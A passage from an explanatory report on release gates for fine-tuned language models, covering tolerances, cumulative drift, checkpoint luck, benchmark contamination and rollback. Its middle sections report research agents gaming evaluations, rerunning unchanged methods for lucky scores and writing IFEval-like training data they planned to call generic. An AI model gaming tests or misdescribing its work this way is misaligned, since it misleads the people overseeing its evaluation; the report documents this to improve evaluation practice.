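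Zeloni and colleagues also tested how well two judges could recognise answers that the supplied documents did not support. Given one supported and one unsupported answer, GPT-4o ranked them correctly about 78% of the time and the cheaper GPT-4.1-nano about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1-nano's output was always in the right format, with plausible explanations, so nothing in it revealed the low accuracy. AGO requires a comparison with human labels before a judge's scores can influence a release.

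### Where tolerances come from

The gates described here allow very different losses: 2 points on general questions in *The Frontier Must Grow*, 3 in AGO's default settings and more than 10 in the gate for automated researchers. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) sets fixed minimum scores for a marketing assistant instead of comparing each version with the last. At least 80% of test tasks must succeed, but early versions scored 92% to 95%, so a later version could lose 12 points and still pass.

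Maiorano chose the limit to allow rapid development while catching serious breakdowns. That aim is reasonable for software that only staff use, but it is not evidence that customers would tolerate a 12-point loss.

A tolerance on a public benchmark is always partly arbitrary, because nobody knows how many customers a one-point drop on MMLU would affect. If the retailer tests on its own prompts, and they are typical of its work, a one-point drop means about 100 more failed conversations a month. The retailer can ask its supervisors how many of these they could correct, and set the limit from that.

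With a fixed limit of, say, 3 points, a model that loses 2.9 points also passes while one that loses 3.1 fails, even though the difference is far smaller than the noise. Having a person review borderline cases avoids this if the reviewer has evidence beyond the score that made the case borderline.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose the retailer fine-tunes its model every quarter and each release loses 1 point on MMLU. Every release passes the 3-point gate because the gate compares each model only with the one before. After ten releases, the score has fallen from 72% to 62%.

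Testing every release on all the earlier tests doesn't by itself prevent this. The programming version of the retention check in *The Frontier Must Grow* runs the tests from every earlier round, but compares each new model with its immediate predecessor. Each model in a series could in principle lose almost 5 points on the first round's test and still pass.

The remedy is to keep the original model and compare every candidate with it as well. With a limit of 3 points from the original, the retailer would block its fourth release, when the total loss reached 4 points. The larger total is also easier to detect. With 1,000 questions, the gate will usually miss a loss of 1 point at a flip rate of 10%. It will detect a loss of 4 points 88% of the time, even if the flip rate has doubled to 20% because the models have drifted apart.

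The retailer needs to compare each candidate with the current release as well as with a fixed reference. If it moves to a newer base model that scores 80%, a candidate that drops to 71% is only 1 point below the original model but 9 points below the one customers are using. The retailer should also choose a new long-term reference when it changes the base model.

The stricter rule will also leave the retailer with no allowance after a few releases. The retailer can then retrain the original model on all the conversations collected so far, instead of fine-tuning one it has already fine-tuned several times. The system in *The Frontier Must Grow* retrains its base model in this way. Its new models still got 14% to 30% of the test questions wrong that their predecessors had answered correctly, though much of that came from chance differences between training runs.

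The spread of the word "goblin" in OpenAI's models shows how a gradual change can escape attention. Use of the word rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, but OpenAI did not consider the increase especially alarming at the time. It rose again in GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 had already begun training when the company found the cause.

### Choosing the best of many checkpoints

During fine-tuning, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and often release the one with the best test results. If they also use that test as the release gate, they are partly selecting for luck, as with the many candidates discussed earlier. The risk that a checkpoint passes by luck grows with the number tested, but more slowly than it would with independent models, because checkpoints from one training run give many of the same answers.

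Repeating the test on a single model has the same effect if the model's answers vary between runs. Chen and colleagues flagged as cheating 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents proposed, and 26 of these involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. One agent called this "a lottery", and one lucky repeat reached the top three for its task. A person who reruns a failed gate until the candidate passes does the same thing, perhaps without meaning to cheat.

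*The Frontier Must Grow* reports a case in which a selected model's lead shrank on new tasks. An eight-billion-parameter model chosen using development tasks solved an average of 24.5 of them, while the original model solved 19.7. On 46 new tasks, the averages were 23.0 and 20.0, and the difference was no longer significant.

Hiding the test questions helps, but developers can still learn from the results. In the same paper, a separate program holds an exam of 889 questions and returns only totals, but the developers used those totals to design later experiments. The exam also consisted of questions that the original model had answered wrongly when they were selected, so almost any change to the model could turn some wrong answers into right ones.

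A new exam of 2,340 questions showed that the old exam had overstated the progress. After the first round of training, the number of correct answers on the old exam had risen from 12 to between 92 and 131, but the average score on the new exam rose only from 8.3% to 8.7%, which is within the range of chance. Later rounds did produce real gains, reaching 16.7% on the new exam.

The questions the retailer reserves for its final test will become less reliable in the same way. Each quarter it can write some new ones from recent conversations and retire those that have already influenced a decision.

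### Training on material like the test

Public benchmark questions can end up in the training data, especially when a developer mixes in general instructions to prevent forgetting. Suppose the mixture includes 50 of the retailer's 1,000 MMLU questions and the model memorises them. Its overall score of 70% would then mean it answered 650 of the other 950 questions correctly, or 68.4%. The measured loss is 2 points, but the loss on unseen questions is 3.6 points, enough to fail the gate.

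Developers can search the training data for copies of test questions. The separate exam program in *The Frontier Must Grow* removes any question that matches a training example after stripping out comments and spaces, but it keeps a program with the same structure and different inputs. A search for exact copies of MMLU questions would likewise miss reworded ones.

Keeping test questions secret does not prevent training on the test's format. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments never saw the test questions, but ten of the flagged methods used training data that imitated a benchmark's format. One agent wrote constraints resembling those in IFEval, one of the three benchmarks in the gate, and planned to describe them as generic. None of these attempts reached the top three.

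This kind of practice can restore the benchmark score without restoring the broader ability. A model might learn to obey a word limit and still ignore a customer's request to answer two questions separately. The retailer can check for this by using its own customers' instructions to test the same ability in a form that appears in no benchmark.

### Tests that have become too easy

A test on which the reference model scores 98% can be a poor detector of damage, even though the score has plenty of room to fall. Suppose fine-tuning cuts the odds of a correct answer by 40% on every question. The odds on this test fall from 49:1 to 29.4:1, which lowers the score to 96.7%, a loss of 1.3 points. On a harder test, the same change lowers a score of 70% to 58.3%, a loss of 11.7 points. A gate that allows a 3-point drop would pass the model on the easy test and block it on the hard one.

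The change on the easy test is clearer in the error rate, which has risen by almost two-thirds, than in the share of correct answers. For a task that customers rely on the model to get right, such as copying a delivery date, a limit on the relative rise in errors may therefore be better than a limit in points.

A test can also be too hard. If the reference model does little better than guessing, its score has little room to fall. Chen and colleagues chose safety benchmarks on which their original models scored between 5% and 90%, to leave room for improvement and avoid tasks the models couldn't do at all. A regression gate needs a similar review whenever the reference model changes, because a test that suited the old model may no longer be useful.

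### What gates do well

Despite these weaknesses, a crude gate is valuable when the loss is large. Any of these rules would reject a model whose GSM8K score fell from 93% to 1%, as in the medical fine-tuning experiment described earlier. The three benchmarks that Chen and colleagues use take minutes on one GPU, so testing every candidate is practical even when there are hundreds. A gate also applies the same questions and limits to every candidate, including one that its developers are eager to release.

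Maiorano's gate found two severe regressions in 38 test runs over four weeks. In both, the assistant had largely stopped citing evidence for its answers. The gate caught them only because it included a simple citation check. When Maiorano removed that check from the analysis, both versions would have passed the remaining checks.

The study can't show how many smaller regressions passed the gate. The test also grew from 59 to 133 scenarios as the developers added harder cases, and the success rate fell. New scenarios make a gate more relevant, but when the test changes, a lower score could mean a worse model or a harder test. Keeping a fixed core of questions alongside the new ones solves this problem.

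### Staged release and rollback

After a candidate passes the gate, the retailer can send it a small share of real conversations and increase the share if nothing goes wrong. This tests the whole system on requests that nobody thought to include in the gate's tests.

It works better with more conversations. At 5% of traffic, the retailer's new model would handle 500 conversations a month. A fault that affects one conversation in 20 would appear about 25 times. A fault that affects one in 1,000 would have a 39% chance of appearing that month, and the retailer would need about six months for a 95% chance of seeing it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a tiny share of them would produce many examples of a rare fault.

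Users in the small trial of GPT-4o liked the model, so more data would not have been enough. A staged release needs to measure harm as well as satisfaction. Complaints are a slow substitute for measuring harm, because early reports can be hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback, as Anthropic found in both investigations of Claude. Anthropic has since promised more gradual releases and waiting periods for changes that might make the model less capable.

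Rollback limits the damage once someone recognises a fault. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, nobody can alter a release after publishing it, and a pointer determines which release is in use, so rolling back means moving the pointer. The retailer should store the old model with its instructions, software version and settings, since restoring the weights alone would not have fixed any of the Claude Code faults. It should also decide beforehand what will trigger a rollback, such as a week in which supervisors accept fewer than 75% of replies.

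Rolling back one version helps less when a fault has developed gradually, because the previous release may have most of the same fault. Rolling back also can't help a customer who has already followed dangerous advice, so the retailer has to test for failures like that before any customer uses the model.
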